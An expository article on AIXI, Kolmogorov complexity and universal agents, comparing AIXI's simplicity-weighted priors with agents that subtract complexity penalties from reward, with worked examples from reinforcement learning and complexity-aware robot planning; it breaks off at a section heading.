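# Combining utility maximisation with complexity penalties in AIXI and other universal agents

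## What are AIXI, expected utility and Kolmogorov complexity?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. It considers every computable hypothesis about that environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) offered it as a formal definition of the problem that researchers in artificial intelligence are trying to solve. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable, but theorists use it as an ideal to compare other agents against.

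AIXI uses simplicity only to weight its hypotheses. An agent could also penalise long descriptions of its own plan or its whole policy, and give up some reward for a shorter description. Such an agent maximises value minus a complexity penalty, V − λK, where K is the length of the description in bits and λ is the utility the agent will give up to shorten it by one bit.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

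The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. In each cycle k, the agent sends an action aₖ to the environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a coin game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before the coins settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

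A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. With fair coins, the best policy is "Always guess 1", since one head comes up half the time and the other two totals a quarter of the time each. A player who does not trust the coins would do better with "Guess 1, but keep count and switch if the coins look biased". A plan is a policy that ignores all percepts. It is a list of actions fixed in advance (1, 1, 2, 0 and so on) that the player carries out however the coins fall. Most policies are not plans, because their actions depend on percepts.

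The value V(π) is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π. Over a hundred rounds with fair coins, "always guess 1" has a value of 50 dollars and "always guess 0" a value of 25. Hutter keeps the total finite by giving the agent a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

Total reward is a special case of utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker is either wet, with utility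 0, or dry with free hands, with utility 10. Leaving the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The scale and zero point of these utilities are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 3 gives the two acts scores of 53 and 43, and the same act wins. Replacing U with xU + y, where x is greater than zero, never changes the choice. But the order of the outcomes alone is not enough to determine it. The encyclopedia also gives a second set of utilities, 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, which ranks the outcomes in the same order. Leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4 because the spacing between the utilities is different. In the first set, "encumbered" lies halfway between worst and best, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above one half. In the second, it lies only a third of the way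 up, so the chance of rain has to exceed two thirds.

Decision theorists usually derive utilities from preferences with a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function represents them. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, the theorem fixes that function only up to a positive multiple and a shift, so preferences don't determine a natural unit of utility. Description length does have a unit, the bit, and this mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to subtract one quantity from the other.

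### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. The programs are self-delimiting: no program is the beginning of another, so the machine needs no extra marker to detect where one ends. Length does not depend on running time, so a ten-line program that takes a billion years to run is still short.

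Legg and Hutter point out that a very short program can print a string of a trillion zeros, by looping a trillion times and printing a 0 each time. The number one trillion takes about 40 bits to write down, and the loop adds a small fixed amount. If a string instead records a trillion tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, and the best available method is to quote it in full. By a bound that Hutter gives, a program that quotes a string needs as many bits as the string has, plus at most twice the logarithm of that length (about 80 bits here), plus a constant.

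Most strings are of the second kind. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so there are too few short programs to produce every string. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that at least a fraction 1 − 2^(−c) of all n-bit strings have a complexity of n − c or more, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

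Environments, plans and policies have complexities too, once someone fixes a way of writing them as strings. The choice of coding scheme matters little so long as a program can translate between the schemes, and the same goes for the choice of machine. This second fact is the invariance theorem. For two suitable universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

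Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the proof to a self-extracting archive. If a friend may lack the program needed to unpack a compressed file, one sends the program with the file. Similarly, any program for U becomes a program for U′ when prefixed with an interpreter for U written in the language of U′. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction.

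The word "suitable" is needed because the theorem does not hold for every universal machine. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a machine that runs a program only if the program appears twice in succession on its input. This machine can still compute anything, so it is universal, but it doubles the complexity of every string, and no constant bounds the increase. The theorem holds for machines that can imitate any other at a fixed extra length, which Vitányi calls optimal. Even for these machines, the constant may be large compared with the quantity of interest. Vitányi criticises experiments that estimated complexities of less than about 20 bits using a related theorem, whose hidden constant he puts at far more than 100. A difference of a hundred bits is negligible for a string of a trillion bits, but it could account for most of the complexity penalty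 on a short policy.

A more serious defect of K is that no program can compute it. A program can only approximate K(x) from above. It starts with the length of a program that quotes x in full, then runs all programs up to that length in parallel, one step at a time. Whenever one of them halts after printing x and is shorter than the best found so far, its length becomes the new estimate. The estimate reaches K(x) after a finite time, because the shortest program eventually halts. But there is in general no way to know when it has reached K(x). Some shorter programs will still be running, and deciding which of them will ever halt is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

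No program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would contain the K-calculator, a search loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. Say it comes to 50,000 bits in all. (If the calculator is longer, we can replace a million with a much larger number, which adds only a few bits.) The program would then print a string that, by construction, no program of fewer than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Shen notes that this argument is a formal version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words.

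Formal proof cannot get around the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any sound formal theory, including standard set theory, there is a constant such that the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "the complexity of x is greater than n" when n exceeds that constant. Shen roughly estimates that the constant is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and machine. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but set theory cannot prove it. Anyone who penalises an agent for complexity can therefore show that a penalty is too high by exhibiting a shorter program, but beyond a certain size can never prove that it is low enough.

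### AIXI

If the agent knew the probabilities with which its environment responds, it could calculate the value of every policy and follow the best one. Hutter calls this sequential decision theory in a new notation. But the agent does not know these probabilities, and AIXI's contribution is to specify what to use in their place.

Each program q represents a possible environment, which the machine simulates by running q on the agent's actions and printing percepts. Because the machine is universal, these programs cover every computable environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, adds that random environments need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones. AIXI keeps only the programs that, given the actions it has taken, reproduce exactly the percepts it has received, so one wrong percept permanently eliminates a program.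 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist whose set of viable theories shrinks as data come in.

Infinitely many programs are consistent with any finite history, so AIXI cannot identify the environment by elimination alone. It gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit of length halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting for prediction in the 1960s and pictured it with coin tosses. If the machine is fed random bits as its program, the chance that it reads exactly q is 2^(−ℓ(q)). Because the programs are self-delimiting, these chances add up to no more than 1. The universal prior gives each environment ν the total weight of all the programs that describe it. The shortest of these contributes so much of the total that ν receives a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)).

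The prior works well for prediction. Solomonoff proved, in the version that Hutter reports, that if a computable distribution μ generates a sequence of bits, the universal predictor's expected total squared error over all time is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant. If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 350.

AIXI then averages each action's reward over the programs that still fit the history, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average. Suppose programs of 10, 12 and 15 bits fitted the history until the latest percept ruled out the 10-bit one. The real AIXI would have infinitely many programs to consider. The two that remain have weights in the ratio of 8 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Suppose also that only one cycle remains. Moving left earns 1 if the 12-bit program is correct and 0 if the 15-bit program is, while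 moving right earns 0 if the 12-bit program is correct and 4 if the 15-bit program is. The expected rewards are 0.89 for left and 0.44 for right, so AIXI moves left.

With more than one cycle to go, the agent has to allow for the fact that it will see the next percept before it takes the next action. The calculation therefore alternates. It takes the best action, averages over the percepts that might follow, takes the best action after each of those, and so on to the end of the agent's life at cycle m. Hutter writes the whole thing in one line:

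aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs consistent with a complete history, past and future. The bracket contains the reward still to come in that history. Evaluating the alternating sums and maxima from the last cycle back to the present one gives the action aₖ.

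A shorter notation describes the same agent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) first mixes all the environments in a class into a single one, ξ, using prior weights w(ν), and defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. With V_ν(π) for the value of policy π in environment ν, and the universal prior for the weights, AIXI is the policy that maximises

Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π)

Legg and Hutter proposed this same sum as a measure of how intelligent any agent π is. AIXI scores highest because it is defined as the agent that maximises the sum.

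AIXI is optimal only in the sense that it earns the highest average reward over all environments under the universal prior. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI* that it does not earn the highest possible reward in each environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a badly chosen universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally in its actual environment. AIXI also inherits the incomputability of K. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, meaning that a procedure exists whose successive answers approach the right one but which never indicates when it has reached it.

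### Four places for a complexity term

Hutter gives a second version of the formula in which the agent is also a program, p. AIXI selects the p that maximises the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q) over all environments q consistent with the history. The weight depends on the length of q but not on the length of p, so a policy of ten billion bits is not penalised relative to one of ten bits.

AIXI therefore doesn't penalise the complexity of what the agent does, though one could add such a penalty. The table compares AIXI's use of complexity with three others. In the last row, h is the outcome, which can be the complete history that results or whatever part of the world the agent's utility U is about, and P_π(h) is the probability of h under policy π.

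| The complexity term is attached to | The agent maximises |
|---|---|
| the hypothesis ν about the environment | Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V_ν(π) |
| the plan a₁…aₘ | V(a₁…aₘ) − λK(a₁…aₘ) |
| the whole policy π | V(π) − λK(π) |
| the outcome h | Σ_h P_π(h) · [U(h) − λK(h)] |

AIXI uses the first and none of the others.

The coin game shows how much the four can differ. Among hypotheses, "both coins are fair" is simpler than "both coins land heads with probability 0.7318", so an agent of the first kind favours it at first, though enough lopsided tosses will reverse that preference. Among plans for a hundred rounds, "1 every time" takes very few bits to describe, while an irregular list of guesses can take nearly 160. A penalty on the policy is different again. "Guess whichever total has come up most often" takes only a few more words than "always guess 1", so its penalty is small, even though the guesses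 it produces may be as irregular as the tosses they respond to.

A penalty on the outcome has almost no effect on this game. The record of a hundred tosses of two fair coins takes about 150 bits to describe on average, however the player guesses. If the player could also stop the tossing, the penalty would favour doing so, because an empty record is very simple.

In the first formula, the complexity term multiplies the value, so doubling every reward doubles the whole sum and leaves the best policy unchanged. The other three subtract the term, so doubling the rewards changes the balance between reward and simplicity unless λ also doubles.

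Legg and Hutter noted that the complexity of an environment can be confused with the complexity of acting well in it, and they gave an example that separates the two. In their example, the environment has an intricate web of relations between actions and observations, but the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. AIXI gives this environment little weight because its description is very long, even though the problem is trivial, since every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. They chose to weight environments by the length of their description, not by the length of a good solution.

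## Does AIXI itself trade reward against simplicity?

AIXI trades reward against simplicity in the sense that it will act on a complicated hypothesis instead of a simple one if enough reward is at stake. But unlike an agent with a complexity penalty, it doesn't subtract anything for bits of complexity. It multiplies each payoff by the weight of the hypothesis under which the agent would receive it, then adds up the products.

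### Multiplying by weights and subtracting a penalty

Suppose that two hypotheses about the environment, A and B, both fit the history, and that A is 10 bits shorter than B. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so A outweighs B by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1. The agent has one action left. Action a gives a reward of 0.0005 if A is true and nothing if B is true, while action b gives a reward of r if B is true and nothing if A is true. If we set the weight of B to 1, the weighted reward is 1,024 × 0.0005 = 0.512 for a and r for b. AIXI therefore chooses b only if r exceeds 0.512.

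If B were 11 bits longer than A, r would have to exceed 1.024. In general, each extra bit in B doubles what the agent must stand to gain if B is true. If total reward is capped at 1, as Legg and Hutter assume, no possible reward is large enough to offset an 11-bit difference here.

Suppose instead that an agent scores each action by its payoff under the hypothesis that favours it, minus λ times the length of that hypothesis. With λ = 0.01, ten extra bits lower an action's score by 0.1 however large the payoffs are, so the agent chooses b whenever r exceeds 0.1005.

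| Extra bits in B | r must exceed (AIXI) | r must exceed (penalty, λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.0505 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.1005 |
| 11 | 1.024 | 0.1105 |
| 20 | 524.288 | 0.2005 |

The subtracted penalty is harsher than AIXI's weighting on a slightly longer hypothesis and far milder on a much longer one. The two agents also respond differently to the size of the rewards, because AIXI compares their ratio with the ratio of the weights, whereas the penalised agent compares their difference with a fixed penalty. If a gave a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.0005, AIXI would choose b despite the ten extra bits only if r were above 51.2, while the penalised agent would need r to be above only 0.15.

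Taking logarithms only partly closes this gap. The logarithm of 2^(−K) · V is log₂ V − K, which resembles value minus a penalty, except that the value is replaced by its logarithm. Ranking actions by log₂ V − K gives AIXI's choice when each action earns reward under only one hypothesis. But most actions earn some reward under several hypotheses, and AIXI sums the products 2^(−K) · V for each action before comparing actions.

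Let r be 0.6, and add a third action c that pays 0.0004 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. The weighted sums are 0.512 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.4096 + 0.3 = 0.7096 for c, so AIXI chooses c. If we instead score each action by its best single value of log₂ V − K, c comes last, because its larger term, 0.4096, is below both 0.512 and 0.6. Adding up the logarithms also fails, because action a earns nothing if B is true and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single improbable hypothesis would rule out action a. Taking the logarithm of the whole sum doesn't change the choice, but the result no longer splits into a value and a complexity.

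### Where simplicity enters, and how evidence overrides it

Hutter uses the weights to stand in for unknown probabilities, so simplicity can affect AIXI's behaviour only through what the agent expects to happen. If one policy has a value of 0.7000 and another, a million bits longer, has a value of 0.7001, AIXI follows the longer one. A penalty of one billionth per bit of policy length would reverse that choice. AIXI may still behave simply if simple behaviour earns the most reward in its environment.

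The weights 2^(−K) are also only a starting point. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the general rule for updating them. After each percept, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave to it. Suppose hypothesis A is that a coin is fair, and B, again 10 bits longer, is that it lands heads three times in four. Each head multiplies the weight of B relative to A by 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. If B is true, it gains an average of 0.19 bits on A per toss, so about 53 tosses make up for its extra length. One bit of evidence offsets one bit of description length, and this trade-off doesn't involve reward. A penalty on a plan or policy doesn't shrink with evidence in this way, since ten extra bits lower its score by 10λ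 however much the agent has learned.

Evidence can overturn a prior weight only if the agent's actions produce that evidence. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a bad enough prior makes AIXI follow some suboptimal policy π forever, provided that the value of π is not too small. Suppose the expected discounted future reward from following π is always 0.3. AIXI assigns probability 0.8 to a hypothesis under which any departure from π permanently ends all reward, and 0.2 to the true hypothesis, under which departing earns 1. The expected reward for departing is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so AIXI stays with π. While it stays, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so their probabilities never change. If π had earned only 0.1, AIXI would have departed and discovered its mistake. Hutter notes that no bound like Solomonoff's for prediction can hold for an agent that acts.

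A percept includes the reward, so every hypothesis contains a rule for rewards, and a simpler rule makes for a shorter program. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe simpler reward functions, like simpler dynamics, as exponentially more likely in advance. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By round 13 the obvious rule is that "yes" always pays, but the questioner intends to shoot the player for a thirteenth "yes". Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer.

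AIXI's weights support that answer, but the fatal rule's extra length is only part of the reason. If the rule is ten bits longer, a player who values life at more than 1,024 notes would have reason to say "no". But a rule that makes "no" fatal in round 13 is about equally long, so the two dangers roughly cancel, leaving the ten dollars as the deciding factor. AIXI expects simple reward rules in such cases but does not prefer them, unless one reads the prior weights themselves as preferences.

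### The same weights applied to scores

Legg and Hutter score agents by the same weighted sum that AIXI maximises, and they call this score universal intelligence. Because total reward is capped, an environment that takes 20 bits to describe can add at most about a millionth to an agent's score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but its universal intelligence is very low because chess has a long description, and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Deep Blue's own complexity does not affect its score.

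A more complex agent can score higher. Legg and Hutter compare two agents, one that keeps statistics on the reward that follows each pair of observation and action, and one that keeps them for the last two cycles. They put both in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. The agent with the longer memory learns to alternate between "up" and "down", but the other cannot. The longer memory requires a larger table, which the measure does not penalise.

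The choice of universal machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine.

### Choosing a model by code length

Averaging over every hypothesis takes far too much computation in practice, so many designs commit to one hypothesis at a time. The designer then has to decide whether reward should influence which one the agent picks.

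In one design that Aslanides and colleagues survey, reward has no influence on the choice of hypothesis. The agent follows the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. For each hypothesis ν, it adds K(ν) to a constant times the number of bits needed to encode the percepts so far using ν's probabilities. It picks the hypothesis with the smallest total and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the 1,024-to-1 example, this agent picks A and takes action a, however large the reward r under B, so it is further than AIXI from trading reward against simplicity.

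Hutter developed a more practical agent on this principle in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009). A function Φ condenses the agent's history into a state, and the agent then treats its environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Solving such a process is routine, so the difficulty lies in choosing Φ. Hutter gives each candidate a cost with three parts:

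Cost(Φ) = bits to encode the states + bits to encode the rewards, given the states + bits to describe Φ

With a coarse Φ, the states take few bits to encode but the rewards take many, because the states leave out information that would predict the rewards. A very detailed Φ has the opposite effect.

In Hutter's example, a fair coin produces an observation of 0 or 1 in each cycle, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The candidates for Φ record different numbers of recent observations, and Hutter ignores the bits needed to describe Φ itself. For 1,000 cycles, his formulas give about 2,015 bits if the state records nothing, 2,036 if it records the last observation, 1,096 for the last two and 1,279 for the last three. The agent therefore records the last two, which are exactly what it needs to predict the reward. With fewer than about 25 cycles of data, recording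 nothing would take the fewest bits.

The agent first chooses Φ, then looks for the actions that earn the most reward. The cost treats rewards as data to predict, and does not favour a Φ because the agent could expect to earn a lot under it. Hutter includes the preference for simplicity mainly to help the agent generalise from its data, not to save computation.

The resulting agent can stop exploring too early. If one treatment cured the first patient and another killed the second, an agent that maximises estimated reward will give everyone the first treatment and never find out whether the second patient was just unlucky. To prevent this, Hutter adds a fictitious state with an enormous reward and records every action in every state as having led there once. After the agent has actually tried an action nine times in a state, the estimated chance that it leads to the fictitious state is one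 in ten, and after 99 tries it is one in a hundred. The agent therefore keeps trying neglected actions until the fictitious reward is too improbable to pursue. Hutter describes this as deceiving the agent, though the deception affects only its actions and not its choice of Φ.

### Adding attainable reward to the score of a hypothesis

An older method, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, puts the optimism into the choice of hypothesis. The control theorists Kumar and Becker proposed it in 1982. Their agent prefers hypotheses that fit the data, but it gives extra credit to those under which it could earn a lot of reward. This looks like wishful thinking, because the reward an agent could earn if a hypothesis were true is no evidence that it is true.

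The justification is that ordinary estimation is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines. It knows that the first pays 1 half the time, and that the second pays 1 with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.8. The true probability is 0.8, but the second machine pays only twice in its first five plays, a result 6.75 times as likely if the probability were 0.4. An agent that acts on the likeliest hypothesis switches to the first machine, learns nothing more about the second, and loses an average of 0.3 per round forever. If the true probability were 0.4 and the agent wrongly believed it was 0.8, it would keep playing the second machine and discover its mistake.

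*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument. In the long run, the likeliest hypothesis correctly predicts the results of the agent's own policy, because the agent keeps observing them. The agent therefore earns what it expects, which cannot be more than the best policy would earn in the real environment. So if the agent is still wrong about the highest attainable reward, it must be underestimating it, an error that Kumar and Becker's extra credit counteracts.

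In the additive form that *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) gives, the agent picks the hypothesis ν that maximises

log P_ν(data) + α(t) · V*(ν)

where P_ν(data) is the probability of the observations under ν, V*(ν) is the highest average reward attainable if ν is true, and α(t) sets the strength of the bias at time t. In the example, the evidence favours 0.4 by ln 6.75 = 1.91, while V* is 0.5 under that hypothesis and 0.8 under the other. Once α exceeds about 6.4, the agent goes back to the second machine. If the true probability is 0.8, the wins accumulate and the hypothesis no longer needs the extra credit. If it is 0.4, each further play adds an average of 0.38 to the evidence against 0.8, and the agent soon leaves again, having lost about 0.1 per play.

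The bias α(t) has to grow without limit, or enough bad luck early on could mislead the agent permanently. It also has to grow more slowly than t, so that the evidence against a false hypothesis, which grows in proportion to the number of times the agent tests it, eventually outweighs the bias.

*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) gives the rule as a product, in which the agent multiplies the likelihood by the attainable reward raised to the power α(t). Here a logarithm turns the product into a sum, because the agent compares single hypotheses and never adds them together. The sum resembles V − λK, since −log P_ν(data) is the length of an efficient code for the data. But that code describes the agent's past observations, and the agent uses the sum to select a hypothesis, not a plan or policy.

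Mete and colleagues proved that with a bias proportional to log t, the agent's total shortfall against the best policy after T steps grows no faster than log T. In their simulations, the method also beat two standard exploration algorithms. However, setting the bias as the proof requires depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which an agent in an unknown environment would not normally know.

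Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, use a version that looks even more like a penalised agent. Before each episode, their agent picks the hypothesis that maximises attainable value minus η times a loss. In the model-based version, the loss is the code length of the past observations. If η is very large, this reduces to ordinary estimation followed by greedy action. They prove that the total shortfall over N episodes grows in proportion to √N, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates and that a hypothesis that fits past data well cannot keep fitting new data badly. It also requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/√N. The exchange rate between value and code length therefore depends on how long the agent will be learning, not on a preference for short codes.

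The method also works with large neural networks. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict its environment and then practises on its own predictions, by adding a training term that shifts those predictions towards outcomes with higher reward. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited practice, the average score rose from 97 to 153 per cent of human level. Results also improved markedly in several games and control tasks where rewards are rare.

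*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that takes optimism to its extreme. The agent starts with a finite list of deterministic hypotheses, picks the one with the highest attainable reward, and acts on it until an observation contradicts it. Then it crosses that hypothesis off and picks again. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent eventually acts optimally. Contradictions must eventually stop, because each one shortens the list. From then on, the agent receives the reward that its hypothesis predicts. This is at least as much as the best policy could earn in reality, because the true hypothesis was still on the list when the agent picked the one with the highest attainable reward.

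Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of mistakes. If each reward counts for 0.9 of the one before, the agent falls more than 0.1 short of the best attainable value (the maximum is 10) in at most about 46 cycles per hypothesis on the list. A Bayesian agent has no such guarantee, even on a finite list where every hypothesis has positive prior weight. The restriction to finite lists matters because, with this kind of discounting, no agent can eventually act optimally in every computable environment.

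AIXI has no separate bonus for exploring. As Genewein and colleagues explain, its expected total reward already includes the value of information that leads to higher rewards later. But this was not enough to make the agent leave π when it gave a disaster a probability of 0.8. An optimistic agent would have left π at once and earned 1. If the disaster had been real, the optimistic agent would have lost everything, but Sunehag and Hutter's theorem would still have held, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present history onwards, and after the disaster all policies are equally good.

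The other two proofs avoid the problem through their assumptions. The 2020 proof by Mete and colleagues assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other under every policy, and Liu and colleagues return their agent to the starting state after every episode. The case for using reward bias to explore is therefore strongest where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

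## How does an agent behave if it pays for the complexity of its plan?

If the price per bit is low enough, an agent that pays for the complexity of its plan still earns the highest possible reward, and the penalty only decides which of the best plans it follows. At higher prices, it gives up reward for a plan with a shorter description. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied this trade-off in a deterministic world that the agent knows completely. The agent therefore has no hypotheses to weigh, and each policy produces a single sequence of actions from a given start. The agent picks the sequence that maximises

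total reward − λK(a₁…a_T)

(They write β for λ.) This penalty applies to the plan, not to what the policy would do in situations that never arise, so a policy with a very long description can still have a low penalty.

### How low a price is low enough

Let d be the gap between the highest total reward that any plan earns and the next highest, and let Kmax and Kmin be the complexities of the most and least complex plans. An agent that picks a plan with less than the highest reward loses at least d. The most it can save in return is λ(Kmax − Kmin). So whenever

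λ < d / (Kmax − Kmin)

the saving cannot make up for the loss, and the agent picks a plan with the highest reward. These plans differ only in their penalty, so it picks the simplest of them.

Suppose a robot makes 118 moves, chooses each from five options, and earns 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. Then d is 1. Writing out a plan in full takes 274 bits plus a small overhead, so the complexities of any two plans differ by at most about 300 bits. Any λ below about 0.003 therefore satisfies the condition. The threshold falls as plans get longer, because Kmax rises. It also falls towards zero if some plan is almost as good as the best.

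At the other extreme, if λ is greater than the difference between the best and worst total rewards, the agent ignores reward and picks the simplest plan. This is because K is a whole number of bits, so the penalty for any other plan is at least λ higher.

Even when the penalty per bit, λ, is between these extremes, the agent may never pick some sensible compromises between utility and complexity. Suppose it can choose a 5-bit plan with utility 0, a 15-bit plan with utility 0.4, or a 20-bit plan with utility 1. It picks the 20-bit plan if λ is below 0.067 and the 5-bit plan if λ is above that. No value of λ makes it pick the 15-bit plan. An agent limited to 15 bits would pick that plan, so a limit on complexity and a penalty for complexity can lead to different behaviour.

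### A robot that prefers simple routes

Stefansson and Johansson tested two algorithms on a simulated robot in a square room. At each step, the robot moves to one of the four neighbouring squares or stays where it is, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the goal square.

The first algorithm, COPS, looks for the simplest of the optimal plans, which is what an agent with a very small λ would follow. It first works out which moves are optimal in each square at each time, ignoring complexity. Then it builds plans from these moves alone, always extending the unfinished plan with the lowest complexity so far. For a room of 60 by 60 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and just enough time to get across, Stefansson and Johansson put the number of optimal plans at around 10³⁶, although the exact number of routes with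 59 moves in each of two directions is about 2.4 × 10³⁴. The search examined only about a million unfinished plans before it found its first simple plan.

Some of the routes it found go straight along one wall and then the next. Others alternate between right and down all the way across. Which kind came first depended on the size of the room, and this seems to be largely due to how Stefansson and Johansson estimated K.

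Since no program can compute K, they used a method that Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*. It cuts the plan into blocks of 12 moves and adds up

Σᵢ [k(xⁱ) + log nᵢ]

where xⁱ is a distinct block, k(xⁱ) is an estimate of its complexity, and nᵢ is the number of times it occurs. A block that occurs four times therefore costs only 2 bits more than a block that occurs once. The values of k come from running a huge number of small programs and counting how often each string comes out, on the principle that strings with short programs come out more often. This takes so much computation that, according to *An Algorithmic Information Calculus for Causal Discovery and Reprogramming Systems* (2017), estimates existed only for strings of up to 12 symbols.

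The method detects regularities within blocks and exact repeats of blocks, but it misses most other patterns. In the 20-by-20 room, the alternating route consists of the same block three times, plus two more moves, and the simplest routes the search found there had an estimated complexity of about 36 bits. The route "right 19 times, then down 19 times" contains three different full blocks and is estimated at 92 bits, yet the shortest programs for the two routes must be about equally long. In the 10-by-10 room, where a route has only 18 moves, the simplest one was estimated at 47 bits, more than an alternating route twice as long.

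A newer version of the method might reduce this error. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) lets blocks share program code, so a second block adds less to the estimate if it resembles the first. But finding the best way to share code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Limits on each stretch of the plan

COPS becomes too slow for long plans. The second algorithm, SCAP, divides the plan into stages of 12 moves and limits the complexity of each stage to L bits. It can then work backwards from the last stage, trying every permitted sequence of 12 moves from every square.

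With L = 26, the robot could only repeat a single action for a whole stage. When the goal was in a corner, this often made it walk into a wall and wait there until the stage ended. For this reason, one robot started closer to the goal than another but arrived later. With L = 28, the robots no longer had to wait. With L = 30, they did almost as well as with no limit.

The walls had made the task easier, because a robot that keeps pushing against a wall ends up in the right row or column without counting its steps. When Stefansson and Johansson moved the goal to the middle of the room, a limit of 26 bits hurt performance much more. Robots that started a multiple of 12 squares away in each direction could still reach the goal and stay there. Some others could only pass over it, so they went back and forth across it for the rest of the time. The remaining robots could never reach it, and one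 of them stayed where it was.

With L = 28, that last robot did reach the goal, by going up to the wall and then down. Each stage of this detour was simple, but the whole route was more complicated than a direct one. Limiting the complexity of each stage can therefore make the whole plan more complex, and a penalty on the whole plan would discourage this.

The limits are hard to interpret in absolute terms. A fixed-length code can encode any sequence of 12 moves in 28 bits, yet a limit of 28 bits ruled out many sequences. The estimates evidently include a large constant, so only the differences between them are informative.

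### Why the cost does not split into one charge per action

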